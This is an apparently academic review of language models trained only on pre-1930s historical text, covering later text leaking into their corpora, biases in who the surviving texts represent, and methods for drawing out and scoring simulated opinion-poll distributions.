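Training only on old text avoids having to remove later knowledge from a model, provided the text really is old. Talkie's cutoff is 31 December 1930, because US copyright has expired on works up to that date. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a corpus of books, newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. Catalogue dates can be wrong, and an old novel may come with a modern introduction, so the team built a classifier to filter out documents containing out-of-period word sequences. Some later text got through anyway. When asked who was president in 1936, Talkie names Franklin Roosevelt and lists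 New Deal laws, and it has some details of the Second World War and the United Nations. Text covering the New Deal could also contain early Gallup results, which is a risk for any study that puts questions from 1936 to Talkie, as Yakura and colleagues did.

TypewriterLM has an earlier cutoff, 1913, and a smaller corpus of 54 billion tokens, nearly 98 percent of it from books in Harvard's library. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) explain how they removed library stamps, web addresses and publishers' notices. They also found that some later volumes got into the corpus because the library's records date a journal by the year it began. A series that started in 1882 included a volume describing Czechoslovakia, which was founded in 1918. An earlier version of the model could describe the Civil Rights Act of 1964, probably because its training data included later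 volumes of the *Journal of the House of Representatives*, which began in 1789.

Keeping later text out is harder still when books carry no publication date. Liu (2026), in *Lüshi-1840*, aimed to train a model on Chinese text composed before 1840 and first dated each book by the earliest dynasty name in its opening lines. This put the works of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, in the Liang dynasty of the sixth century. Liu rebuilt the corpus and then searched it for signs of later text that the cleaning rules had not used, since a search for the same terms would have shown only that the rules had been applied. The search still found at least four books that appear to be too late, and a medical classic with 2,741 notes by its 1924 editor.

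Scanned pages must also be converted to text, and the software that does this makes many mistakes. Levine and colleagues found that, for a given amount of computing, training on conventionally scanned text achieved only 30 percent of the performance of training on human transcriptions. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to 70 percent. Newer systems built on language models read old pages more accurately, but they sometimes insert modern facts, which can cause leakage. Luo and colleagues discarded poorly scanned books, which improves the text but shrinks the corpus.

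A model trained this way continues text but doesn't reliably answer questions. Developers usually fix this by training it on modern example conversations. The Talkie team instead used questions and answers from etiquette manuals, cookbooks, letter-writing guides and encyclopedias. But they then used Claude, a present-day model, to judge Talkie's answers, and finished with simulated conversations between the two. They concede that this shapes Talkie's behaviour anachronistically, and an earlier version wrote in listicles after such training. The same process could also give Talkie a preference for agreeable, balanced answers, which would be much harder to notice in a poll.

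Luo and colleagues set a stricter rule for TypewriterLM's chat training, under which every answer could use only words from a pre-1913 source passage and a short list of function words such as "the". They used Claude to write the first thousand questions, which people then checked, and trained their own model to write the rest. A survey researcher can also avoid chat training by giving the original model sentences to complete.

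### Surprise before and after the cutoff

Whether a cutoff held is something researchers can test from outside. Text to which a model gives a low probability is "surprising" to it. If a model has read nothing about events after 1930, descriptions of them should surprise it more than descriptions of earlier events. Luo and colleagues took 2,344 events from Wikipedia's timelines for 1700 to 2025 and measured

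surprise = −ln(probability of the description) / (ln 2 × length in bytes),

which gives the average number of bits per byte. They then divided the average after each model's cutoff by the average before it.

| Model | Cutoff | Surprise before | Surprise after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie-1930 (before chat training) | 1930 | 1.138 | 1.605 | 1.41 |
| TypewriterLM (before chat training) | 1913 | 1.235 | 1.604 | 1.30 |
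| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 2023 | 0.855 | 1.214 | 1.42 |

Llama's ratio of 1.42, in the last row, is slightly higher than Talkie's, even though Llama is a modern model trained on text about the whole twentieth century. This does not show that events after 1930 are as surprising to a modern model as they are to Talkie, because the two ratios split the events at different years. Llama's ratio compares events before and after 2023, its own cutoff, and only 38 events fall after it. When the team plotted surprise by decade, Llama's line stayed flat and even declined slightly towards recent times, while the historical models' lines rose around their cutoffs.

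The ratio is still weak evidence by itself. Later events might be harder to predict because of their vocabulary, and the only way to check is to compare another model's scores on the same events. The ratio is also an average, so it hides small leaks. For example, Talkie has a higher ratio than TypewriterLM even though Talkie can name the president of 1936.

Liu measured how many bits his own model and a modern reference model each needed to encode a Chinese court history compiled between 1914 and 1927. His model needed 0.958 times as many bits as the reference for events up to 1820 and 1.326 times as many for events after 1840, so the later figure is 1.38 times the earlier one. This later-to-earlier ratio was between 0.99 and 1.01 for four other modern models, which makes it unlikely that the later passages are just harder to predict. In smaller models, adding later court records to the training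 text lowered the ratio from 1.33 to 1.16.

The rise began in the 1820s rather than in 1840, because the court records in the corpus end in 1820. A model's effective date can therefore be earlier than its official one. Liu found late material by searching the corpus, but none of his tests on the model revealed it.

Direct questions can find individual leaks. Luo and colleagues asked the models about 1,744 of the events and had another model, Gemini, mark the answers. The chat version of Talkie gave correct information on 53.3 percent of events before its cutoff and 0.9 percent of those after it. For one version of TypewriterLM, the figures were 20.3 and 0.6 percent. These leak rates are low, but a model that can't give correct information about most events before its cutoff might also fail to reveal later information that leaked into its training data. The team also warns that social values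 from after 1913 may have leaked in without showing up in answers about events. That would be the most damaging kind of leak for simulating opinion polls.

### What the Chronologic benchmark measures

A model can be free of leakage and still represent its period badly. *Chronologic*, the benchmark by Underwood and colleagues, has 866 questions based on 187 texts from 1831 to 1930. Each question comes with a description of who is supposed to be answering, such as "an American encyclopedia published in 1897". The questions ask for facts, a missing sentence, a new passage or a line of dialogue. The team avoided famous books and checked for memorisation by hiding obscure names in 16 of the texts. Four models made 240 attempts to fill in the names and got none right.

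One scoring method compares the probability a model gives to the authentic answer with the probabilities it gives to wrong or anachronistic ones. Talkie gave the authentic answer the highest probability on 39.5 percent of the fill-in questions, compared with 18.2 percent for a model of the same design trained on web text. Fine-tuning on period text raised a small Qwen model's score from 8.6 to 36.2 percent. Much of the difference may be due to style, since modern models tend to give modern-sounding sentences higher probabilities. On questions of knowledge and inference, the gap between Talkie and the web-trained model was much smaller, at 44.0 against 34.1 percent. Answer options such as "approve" have no period style, so Talkie's advantage may shrink in a survey too.

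The order reversed when models wrote their own answers. On tasks asking for new passages or dialogue, GPT-5.6 scored 71.7 and Talkie's chat version scored 32.9, on a scale where authentic answers average 90. GPT-5.4 fell from 68.0 to 54.3 when it received descriptions belonging to other questions, so the models do use the context. They still tend towards caricature, with too many "thees" and "thous" and excessively pious women. A caricatured respondent of 1936 would disapprove of working wives too often, while hindsight would probably make her approve too often, so the two errors could cancel in a total.

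The benchmark provides little evidence that a model can correctly estimate what percentage of Americans in the 1920s held each view, because that is a different task from writing one convincing answer from an American of that time.

### Predicting a survey before anyone has taken it

If predictions are made before a survey is run, its results cannot be in the model's training data. For *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*, researchers at Johns Hopkins University built a simulated respondent for each of the 1,271 people who had taken the 2025 Baltimore Area Survey, using their demographic details and their answers to 258 questions. GPT-4.1 then answered 22 questions that were not in the 2025 survey. The team registered its predictions, tests and success thresholds on 8 July 2026, before the next wave of the survey began, and later compared the predictions with the answers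 of 1,161 residents.

The simulation ranked the questions by average answer fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.71. Two simple statistical methods using the 2025 answers reached about 0.2. The simulation also predicted which questions would divide city from county residents (0.88) and Black from white residents (0.68), but not which would divide conservatives from liberals (0.08). Ten of the 22 questions had appeared in the 2024 survey. Without them, the correlation for average answers rose to 0.80, so memory of the 2024 survey does not explain the result.

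The percentages were less accurate. The model put 85 percent of residents in the category that walks a few times a week, but the survey found 16 percent. The model also gave its respondents too much knowledge. It predicted that 4 percent of residents would know nothing about Homeland, a Baltimore neighbourhood, but 56 percent said they knew nothing about it. That comparison comes from an exploratory analysis of 11 neighbourhoods, so the exact gap deserves little weight. This problem differs from remembering results or using later knowledge, because the information was available at the time but most people didn't have it. A date in the prompt would not remove the problem, and simulated Americans of 1936 might likewise know far too much about the Supreme Court.

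Nobody can preregister a prediction for 1936 and then send out interviewers, and no archive holds 258 earlier answers from each respondent. As a partial substitute, where the individual answers to an old poll survive, historians can calculate a result that nobody has published, such as approval among Southern women who lived on farms. The model may have memorised the national total, but it can't have memorised an unpublished breakdown. If it matches published totals closely but does worse on unpublished breakdowns than the smaller samples would explain, memorisation is a likely reason.

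### Checks to run, in order

1. **Establish what the model could have read.** For a recent survey, use answers collected after the model's release. *Fake Date Tests* (2026) prefers the release date to the maker's stated cutoff, which is often vague or wrong. For a period-bounded model, search the corpus for later names and terms that its filter did not use, and check the dates of journal volumes.

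2. **Ask for the poll result outright.** Give the pollster, the year and the wording, and request the percentages. According to *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025), Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu found that models often reproduced past economic figures almost exactly, even under instructions to respect the date. Test memory of the question separately. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) asked models for the wording of a Lithuanian questionnaire and typically got sentences far from the published ones, but a model can forget a question and still remember its result.

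3. **Put the same request to a model that cannot know the answer.** Some correct answers are good guesses. Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026), in *Reading or Remembering?*, gave models only a date and asked about economic growth. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, models trained only on earlier text still reached up to 0.64. A present-day model has to beat that kind of baseline before its success counts as memory.

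4. **Test for hindsight with indirect questions.** Use ones like the Tokyo Olympics question, where the later event affects the answer but doesn't appear in the prompt. With a period-bounded model, also compare its surprise at later events with a modern model's on the same text.

5. **Compare accuracy on remembered and unremembered polls.** If the model does well mainly where it could also recite the result, its score reflects memory. Worse results on polls taken after its training ended are weaker evidence, because *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) shows that outdated background knowledge can produce the same drop.

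6. **Score the model on results it cannot have seen.** Fix the model, the prompt and the scoring rule first. Then use unpublished breakdowns of old polls or a survey still to come, and report this score separately from the score on published totals.

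## Who is missing from the historical text

Once researchers have removed later text, a period-bounded model has only the text that people of the time wrote and others then printed, kept, scanned and cleaned. Most people's opinions were lost at one of these steps. A married cotton weaver in Lancashire in 1880, for example, earned a wage and presumably had a view on whether wives should, but almost everything about her makes that view less likely to be in any model's training data.

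### From a weaver's opinion to a training corpus

A weaver who couldn't write left a written record of her opinion only if someone else took it down. Shorthand writers did this for witnesses and defendants at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, and Luo and colleagues included a collection of the court's proceedings in TypewriterLM's corpus. The collection supplies 39 million of the corpus's 54 billion tokens, or 0.07 percent. Parliamentary debates, in which every speaker was a man, supply five times as many.

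Someone who could write still needed a publisher. In *Whose news?*, Beelen, Lawrence and colleagues (2025) compared the British newspapers digitised so far with the press as it once existed, using Mitchell's *Newspaper Press Directory*, a Victorian reference work for advertisers that listed each paper's price and politics. They note that newspapers had strong commercial reasons to reflect the outlook of people with property. Only a few papers addressed the working class, although it made up most of the population.

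Editors' choices about what to cover differed by party. When Conservative papers wrote about social groups, their distinctive words included "gentry" and "earl", while those of Liberal papers included "people", "joiner" and "miner". A weaver was probably more likely to appear in a Liberal paper, but an article about wages could mention her without printing her opinion.

British newspapers survived well once printed. Beelen and colleagues rarely found a title in the directory that was missing from the British Library's catalogue, although the directory itself had gaps and omitted several suffragette papers. But they could count only titles, not issues, and there is no directory of private letters to compare with those that remain.

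Far more is missing because it was never scanned. The team estimates that about 20 percent of British newspaper titles had been digitised by 2021. Liberal papers' share of the digitised titles was about ten percentage points higher than their share of all titles, while neutral and independent papers' shares were generally around five points lower each. This was partly because the curators of the early projects wanted long-running, "serious" papers for academic users.

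The choices of a single library can matter even more. In *Wieszcz-XIX*, Kocur (2026) assembled 3.1 billion words of Polish published between 1800 and 1918, and 78.6 percent of the text came from the Jagiellonian Digital Library in Kraków. The corpus lacks what Kocur considers the best newspapers of the period, which are held by Poland's National Library, because the library's server was refusing requests for their text when he collected the corpus in the summer of 2026.

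Copyright would not exclude something a weaver wrote in 1880, but it would exclude a letter her granddaughter sent to a newspaper in 1936, after Talkie's cutoff. Beelen and colleagues suspect that copyright also helps explain why there are fewer digitised British newspapers from after 1900.

The software that turns scanned pages into text causes further losses, mostly in cheap newspapers. Beelen and colleagues listed the words that best distinguished one group of newspapers from the rest, and found that many were strings of misread letters.

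| Newspapers | Likely recognition errors among their most distinctive words |
|---|---|
| Liberal | 42.5% |
| Neutral | 13% |
| Conservative | 1.5% |
| One penny or less | 38% |
| More than one penny | Under 1% |

These figures show which newspapers suffer most from misreadings, and the team guesses that poor paper and ink are to blame. They are not error rates for whole newspapers, because a list of a group's distinctive words will naturally collect its peculiar misreadings. Mixed-up text may be a worse problem than individual wrong letters. Kocur tried to correct twenty Polish passages by hand. In eleven, only 0.68 percent of the characters were wrong, but he could not repair the other nine, where the software had interleaved two columns or inserted pieces of a neighbouring article.

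Filters remove some of this damage, but they also remove some good text. Kocur's cleaning dropped lines with too few alphabetic words, which cut 12.3 percent of the downloaded text and about half of its digits, so the corpus is short of price lists and tables. Luo and colleagues discarded fragments with a high proportion of capital letters or symbols, which often indicate a bad scan. If cheaply printed material scans worst, filtering for scan quality also removes more of it than of other print, although neither team intended this.

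### Why more text does not fix the error

Suppose that 20 percent of the population produces 80 percent of the text. Half of this group approves of working wives, but only 10 percent of everyone else does. These numbers are invented, chosen so that the total equals Gallup's figure for 1936:

approval among the public = 0.2 × 50 + 0.8 × 10 = 18 percent

approval in the text = 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 10 = 42 percent

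The text is 24 points too high. For any two groups,

error = (first group's share of the text − its share of the population) × (its approval − the other group's approval),

which here is (0.8 − 0.2) × (50 − 10) = 24.

This formula does not include the size of the corpus. If the text held 100 independent opinions, chance could easily move the result ten points either side of 42. With a million opinions, chance would move it by about a tenth of a point, but the result would still center on 42. The *Literary Digest* poll of 1936 had the same problem.

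An 80 percent share, which gives the first group 16 times as much text per head as the second, is plausible because the losses multiply. Excluding copyright, which treats both groups alike, there are seven steps between an opinion and the corpus. If the first group's views are one and a half times as likely as the second's to get through each step, the first group ends up with about 17 times as much text per head.

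The formula also implies that a model's accuracy will vary from question to question for reasons unrelated to its quality. The error is zero when the groups agree and changes sign when the writing group approves less than the other.

Trends are somewhat safer. If approval rises by 20 points in both groups, it rises by 20 points in the text too. But if the first group's share of the text falls from 80 to 60 percent while nobody changes their mind, approval in the text drops from 42 to 34 percent. A similar shift could easily happen in a corpus of British newspapers, because independent papers were rare in the mid-nineteenth century and the largest category by the 1920s.

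More text helps when it differs from the text already collected. Beelen and colleagues ordered the digitised newspapers by when they were scanned, and found that the political skew shrank as the collection grew. About a third of the way through, scanning had shifted sharply towards neutral papers, as the priority moved from academics to people researching local and family history. This change in selection reduced the skew, which more of the same papers would have left unchanged.

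Agreement among several models is also poor evidence of accuracy. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) reports that language models from four organisations misrepresent minority writing systems in the same way. It attributes this to the written record, which consists largely of what outsiders wrote about the people who used those scripts. That conclusion is a little hasty, since four companies that collect text from the web may collect much of the same text. Either cause could lead models to agree on the same error. Historical models have this problem too. TypewriterLM's corpus is almost entirely Harvard's books, and Levine and colleagues credit the Institutional Data Initiative, which released those books, among the sources of Talkie's corpus.

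Silicon sampling can give weavers their proper share of the simulated respondents. But the model still has to draw their opinions from its training text, and other people wrote most of the text about weavers.

### Who answers when nobody specifies a speaker

In *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?*, the historian Benjamin Breen, who tested Talkie before its release, reports asking 70 instances of it for their profession, age and place of residence. The replies overwhelmingly described men, and a surprising number gave London as the place of residence. The professions included physician, journalist, gentleman and compositor. Boing Boing's *Talkie is an AI language model trained only on pre-1931 texts* similarly compares using the model to talking to "an educated gentleman of the high imperial era".

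The seventy self-descriptions reflect how authors introduced themselves in print and the etiquette manuals in Talkie's chat training, so they do not measure who wrote the corpus. Still, a researcher who asks Talkie the working-wives question without giving it a backstory should assume that the answer reflects something like this gentleman's point of view.

The simulated respondent may also be answering from the wrong decade. When Breen asked 100 instances of Talkie what year it was, the median answer was around 1860. In one reply, James Buchanan was president and Lincoln was expected to succeed him. A 1936 poll was taken six years after Talkie's cutoff but about 76 years after that median.

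Underwood and colleagues noticed the opposite tendency when they asked Talkie for prose from a particular nineteenth-century decade. The prose tended to sound too modern, which they think is because publishers produced more books as the century went on. The two findings are compatible, because Breen's prompt gave no date and theirs did. A survey prompt for Talkie should therefore state the year, but this will not necessarily produce that year's opinions.

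It is harder to measure what such a model learns about people who did not write the corpus, as Kocur's audit shows. He trained models from scratch on the Polish text and gave them openings from documents that mentioned no national, ethnic or religious group. The largest model, with 349 million parameters, generated 2,577 continuations. A word list flagged 320 of them, or 12.4 percent, as mentioning such a group. Kocur then read 32 of the flagged passages in random order and judged three prejudiced under a written definition.

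Three out of 32 is about 9 percent, which would make prejudiced passages roughly 1 percent of all continuations. With so few cases, the true rate could be several times higher or lower, and the upper end of Kocur's interval is seven times the lower end. He also had five present-day models apply the same definition to 301 passages flagged by an earlier word list, but the results were inconclusive, with the share classified as prejudiced ranging from 6.3 to 39.9 percent depending on the model.

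Models produce more about a group when the prompt names it. Given the period phrase "The Jewish question in Galicia", a smaller model in the series produced a stock figure of antisemitic writing, the Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness. The largest model produced text in the tone of a demographic report, with invented statistics. The text put 700,000 foreign Jews in the province and, a few lines later, gave an earlier total of 82,000 Jews there.

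Historians cannot use these results to estimate what share of Poles in 1900 were antisemitic, because the audit counts passages of imitation newspaper text, including birth notices. The results do show a risk of using backstories. If such a model is asked to answer as a Jewish tavern-keeper in Galicia, it may well answer as the character that hostile journalists invented.

### Film characters and survey respondents

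There are no polls from the nineteenth century, so researchers cannot compare the opinions in print with those of the public. They can do so for recent decades, and *Narrative Sharpens Gender Gaps* (Chi, Jamalova and colleagues, 2026) compares the opinions in American films with those of the public.

They took the scripts of 160 films released between 1990 and 2019 and collected the dialogue and actions of 734 leading characters, 484 male and 250 female. A language model playing a psychologist, a linguist and a sociologist wrote 15 short observations about each character. GPT-5-mini then received the observations, with the character's name, age and period, and answered three questions from the World Values Survey as that character. The team compared the answers with those of real Americans in the same decades. The questions asked whether

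- men should have more right to a job than women when jobs are scarce,
- men make better political leaders than women do, and
- a university education is more important for a boy than for a girl.

Female characters rejected all three statements more strongly than male characters did. The gap between men and women was modest and fairly stable among real respondents, but much wider among the characters. The characters' average answers also varied more from decade to decade, with no consistent trend.

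The characters' average answers were also wrong. They were more egalitarian than the public's on political leaders (by 0.77 points) and university education (by 1.21 points), but less egalitarian on jobs (by 1.57 points). The paper treats all three items as five-point scales. If the survey offered fewer options in some years, part of these differences comes from the scales.

Chi and colleagues suggest that fiction contains more extreme positions than the public holds because heroes embody values the audience aspires to and villains hold views the film condemns. That is plausible, but the experiment cannot separate the effect of the films from that of the model. The team left gender out of the prompt and concluded that the gap came from the characters' behaviour, but the prompt included the characters' names, and most names reveal gender. GPT-5-mini may also have been trained on reviews and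 plot summaries of these films, which were popular. The team acknowledges that it has not yet run the obvious control of giving the model only a name, an age and a period to see how much of the gap remains.

If the result holds up, correcting a corpus with a single adjustment will be difficult. Making these characters less egalitarian to correct their answers about leaders would make their answers about jobs less accurate.

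### What can be done about the corpus

Pollsters usually correct a skewed poll by reweighting it. In the worked example, multiplying the weight of the first group's text by a quarter and everyone else's by four brings the estimate back to 18 percent. This assumes that the text filed under the larger group expresses that group's own opinions. If outsiders who share the first group's views wrote half of it, the larger group's apparent approval is 30 percent instead of 10, and the reweighted estimate is 34 percent, which is more accurate than the unweighted estimate but still 16 points too high.

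Pollsters take their weights from a census. For newspapers it isn't even clear what the right shares would be. Beelen and colleagues tried three standards: each political category's share of all published titles, equal shares for every category, and a compromise between the two. For the compromise, a category with c titles out of N receives the score

c / (N + c × p),

and the scores are then rescaled to add up to 1. With p at zero this reproduces the published shares, and as p grows the categories become more equal. If 90 of 100 papers are Liberal and 10 are Radical, setting p to 10 gives them 64 and 36 percent. But no fact about Victorian Britain makes 10 the right value. Using the published shares avoids the choice but builds in the bias of the press itself, since a collection with no Radical papers at all could pass as representative when so few were ever published. Readership would be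 a more natural basis, but reliable circulation figures are missing after the 1850s. The team uses its weights to diagnose a collection and doubts that anyone can construct an unbiased one.

Training also limits how much weight a document can be given in practice, because giving it more usually means showing it to the model more often. To raise the Old Bailey proceedings from 0.07 percent to 10 percent of TypewriterLM's training text, Luo and colleagues would have to repeat them about 150 times. The model would probably memorize the trials without necessarily learning how Londoners thought.

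Adding new sources is better where they exist. Breen suggests that researchers build composite portraits of ordinary people from court testimony, letters, account books, parish records and probate inventories. He also proposes replacing the etiquette manuals in Talkie's chat training with Old Bailey transcripts, which would require few resources. This would change the style of the model's answers, but most of its information about opinion would still come from the same books and newspapers. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* likewise recommends adding people's descriptions of their own culture, but warns that the work is laborious and cannot be automated.

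These sources also have selection problems. Letters and diaries come from people who could write and whose families kept the papers. Court testimony is limited to the case, so a weaver testifying about a stolen coat is not asked her opinion of married women's work. Training on these sources would very likely make a simulated weaver sound more like a real one, but it is unclear whether it would bring simulated percentages closer to poll results. Researchers could test this for the 1930s by training two otherwise identical models, one with the extra sources and one without.

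The easiest remedy is to claim less and present the model as representing printed text rather than public opinion. Yakura and colleagues want every study that uses a historical model to report what the corpus contains, what the model does and does not represent, and how its views compare with evidence from the time. They also ask how long after the model's cutoff that evidence dates from, which is about six years for Talkie and the first Gallup polls. Labeling the model this way doesn't make its answers more accurate, but it makes the gap between the model and a poll worth measuring, as Chi and colleagues do with the gap between films and the survey.

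If a model is a voice of print, its answers should be closest to those of educated professional men and furthest from those of groups such as farm women with little schooling. Researchers can check this wherever individual answers survive. If the model's answers are equally far from every group's, the missing writers are not the main problem. The polls need to be weighted, because Gallup's early samples also had too few women and too many people who had been to college. A model could therefore match an unweighted poll from 1936 because the poll and the printed record have similar biases.

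## Getting answer distributions from a model and scoring them

A model can give quite different percentages for the same question depending on how a researcher asks for them. The comparison with a poll also depends on the measure of error, and some common measures give good scores to answers that contain almost no information about public opinion.

### Three ways to ask

There are three ways to get an answer distribution from a model. The first, silicon sampling, collects one answer from each of many simulated respondents. The second reads the probability that the model assigns to each option, usually to a letter such as A, B or C. The third asks the model to state the percentages itself, for example what percentage of Americans in 1936 would have approved, which gives a verbalised distribution.

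*Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, 2024) tested five models on US political questions, cross-national surveys and people's interest in 235 books. It compared three ways to get an answer distribution from a model: percentages the model stated, the probabilities it assigned to the answer options, and a string of 30 answers it wrote in one go (ABBBAAB...). It measured error by total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions. This equals the share of answers that would have to change to make the two identical.

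| Source of the distribution | Average error |
|---|---|
| GPT-4, stated percentages | 0.229 |
| GPT-4, string of 30 answers | 0.278 |
| Even split across the options | 0.363 |
| GPT-4, option probabilities | 0.550 |
| Everyone gives the true most common answer | 0.712 |

GPT-4's option probabilities did worse than an even split, which takes no knowledge at all. The reason is that they put nearly everything on one or two options. The team got the same result with a biased coin. Even when the prompt told the model how often the coin came up heads, its probabilities for "H" and "T" were badly off, while its stated percentages and its strings of 30 flips were close. (Part of the strings' disadvantage in the table is noise, since 30 answers drawn from the true distribution would still have an average error of 0.115.)

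This comparison left out the first method, one request per simulated respondent. Gong, Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses*, tested it with GPT-4o-mini on 84 questions from a 2022 survey of about 60,000 Americans. For each of 20 demographic groups, they asked the model once for the group's percentages and 20 times to answer as a member of the group. The stated percentages were closer to the survey in 77.3 percent of cases. The simulated individuals' answers varied far too little, with a standard deviation that was too small by 0.423 on average. The standard deviation from the stated percentages was too large, but by only about a tenth as much.

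*BehaviorBench* (2026) found that most general-purpose models describe a distribution better than they simulate it, but that models fine-tuned on human behaviour tend to do the reverse. Centaur, the model trained on psychology experiments, ranked second on sampled answers and last on stated percentages. A researcher with a model fine-tuned on survey records should therefore try both methods. A period-bounded model was trained on very little text that reports public opinion in percentages, so researchers may have to rely on its option probabilities or completed sentences.

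Asking for percentages also carries the greatest risk of leakage, because newspapers and pollsters publish results in that form and the model may repeat a figure it has memorised. GPT-4o-mini's training data ended seven months after the 2022 survey came out, and Gong and colleagues acknowledge that it may have included summaries of the results. Unpublished breakdowns therefore allow a fairer comparison of the methods.

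*Speak vs. Know* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2026) found that models' stated percentages and option probabilities gave different most popular answers on 37 percent of World Values Survey questions, averaged over three models. The stated percentages were a little too even, and the option probabilities were far too concentrated. On a scale where 0 is unanimity and 1 is an even split, real answers averaged 0.77, stated percentages 0.83 to 0.87, and option probabilities 0.17 to 0.51.

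Liu and colleagues consider the disagreement a defect because the stated percentages do not describe what the model would answer. They propose a weighted mix of the two distributions. Across six models and three datasets, the mix raised agreement with the model's own top answer from 71.6 to 95.6 percent of questions, but the total variation distance from human answers also rose, from 0.288 to 0.338. This makes the mix worse for comparisons with an old poll, where the goal is to match the public's answers and the model's own choice doesn't matter. The mix might be useful if the simulated respondents were going to do something afterwards, such as argue with each other.

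### Spread across samples and spread across people

Suppose a researcher sends a model the same backstory, a 52-year-old Baptist from Ohio, 100 times, and the model gives "disapprove" a probability of 90 percent and "approve" 10 percent. Most software has a setting called temperature (T), which raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. At a temperature of 1, the probabilities don't change, and about ten of the 100 answers will be "approve". At a temperature of 2, the probability of "approve" rises to √0.1 / (√0.1 + √0.9), or 25 percent, and near zero it falls to almost nothing. These differences come only from the temperature, since the model and the backstory stay the same.

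In *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026) asked the model to state percentages, partly because variation across a model's responses need not represent variation in the population. They asked for each set ten times, but only to average out the model's inconsistency.

In practice the repeated answers usually vary too little. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) found that asking repeatedly for a single travel destination produced very few different places, while asking once for a distribution produced 34 or 35. The most thorough evidence on surveys is an October 2026 audit, *Probable but Not Valid*, by Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė. They used 263 Lithuanian employees' answers to 68 questions about their work, and sent the profiles of 30 of these employees to 31 models 20 times each. A model's repeated answers typically varied as much as if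 it gave one answer 90 percent of the time and another 10 percent, while the real employees' answers varied about as much as if four answers were equally popular.

A real person asked the same question 20 times would also repeat the same answer, so consistency is not a fault in a single simulated respondent. But the variation between simulated respondents then has to come from their profiles, and profiles account for little of the variation in people's answers. When Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė fitted a regression to other employees' answers, using eleven facts such as age, education and position, it predicted a person's answers only 1.0 percent better than the overall answer frequencies did. Most of the variation was among people with similar profiles.

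Option probabilities require fewer requests than repeated sampling and can replace it if the two methods agree. *Survey Response Generation* (2025) cites evidence that a model's most probable first token often differs from the answer it writes out, but *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026) found that the two matched closely on World Values Survey questions. Agreement may well depend on the model and the prompt, and a few hundred generated answers are enough to check it. It would only show that both methods describe the model's choices, which could still be far from the public's.

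### Order and wording

Some order effects belong in a simulation because people show them too. *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality* (2026) describes a September 1997 poll in which Gallup asked half the respondents about Bill Clinton's honesty before Al Gore's and the other half in the opposite order. The order changed the answers. If an archive has kept the full questionnaire, the simulation should use the same question order.

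A model's preference for an option because of its position is an error. *AuAu* (2026), a test of authoritarian attitudes in language models, cites a study by Rupprecht and colleagues in which models favoured whichever option came last. In *AuAu*'s own check, reversing the order of the options moved the average answer by only about 0.03. But that figure is an average over many models, so opposite shifts in different models could have cancelled out.

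The simplest precaution is to run the question with the answers in both orders and average the results. If approval is really 18 percent and the last option always gains ten points, the model's estimate will be 8 percent with "approve" first and 28 percent with "approve" last, and the average will be correct. Real biases won't cancel exactly, but the gap between the two runs shows how much the order matters.

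The evidence on whether wording affects models' answers is mixed. Daryani and colleagues cite a result from *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025), in which stated distributions from the original and altered prompts had correlations above 0.96. But a high correlation does not rule out a uniform shift, since it would still be 1 if a new wording raised every figure by five points. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė cite work by Tjuatja and colleagues in which models reacted to changes of wording that do not affect people. *QSTN* (2025), a software package for running questionnaires on models, can reverse options, remove "don't know", swap in synonyms and paraphrase whole questions, so researchers can see how much a score changes across these variants.

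Researchers should settle all of this before they see a score, because otherwise they could report whichever result is better. In the Lithuanian audit, one model's probabilities scored 0.68 overall when the researchers rounded its average answer to the nearest option, and 0.79 when they took its most likely option.

### Measuring the distance

Total variation ignores the order of the options. If 10 percent of the public moves from "very bad" to "fairly bad", the total variation is 0.10, and it is also 0.10 if they move all the way to "very good". The Wasserstein distance takes account of how far answers move. For K ordered options, let P and Q be the cumulative shares of the two distributions, meaning the share choosing option j or any option before it. Then

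W = (sum of |P − Q| over the first K − 1 options) / (K − 1).

Dividing by K − 1 puts the distance on a scale from 0, when the distributions are identical, to 1, when everyone has moved from one end to the other. On a question with two options, it is the difference in percentages. With four options, the small move in the example above gives 0.033 and the large one gives 0.10.

Saha and colleagues, who built the *ChronoCulture* benchmark, give a real example from Bangladesh, where a survey asked whether army rule was a good or bad way of governing the country.

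| Answer | 1996 | 2018 | Cumulative, 1996 | Cumulative, 2018 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very good | 1.0% | 13.1% | 1.0 | 13.1 | 12.1 |
| Fairly good | 5.8% | 25.9% | 6.8 | 39.0 | 32.2 |
| Fairly bad | 23.1% | 22.2% | 29.9 | 61.2 | 31.3 |
| Very bad | 70.1% | 38.9% | 100 | 100 | 0 |

The three gaps total 75.6 points, and dividing by three gives 25.2 points, or a distance of about 0.25. The share of people who rated army rule favorably rose from 7 to 39 percent. Yet "very bad" was the most common answer in both years, so a test that scored only the most common answer would have shown no change.

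This happens often. The most common answer stayed the same in 68.2 percent of the benchmark's survey pairs in which opinion shifted. The opposite error is rarer. When Americans rated the conflict between the unemployed and people with jobs, the most common answer changed from "not very strong" in 1987 to "strong" in 1992, although the distance between the two years' answer distributions was just 0.024.

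Comparing average answers fails when a public splits. If everyone moves from the middle of a scale, half to each end, the average doesn't change, but the Wasserstein distance is 0.5. Averages would have worked for Bangladesh, where opinion moved in one direction all along the scale. The Wasserstein distance makes the debatable assumption that options are equally spaced, so moving from "very bad" to "fairly bad" counts as much as moving from "bad" to "good".

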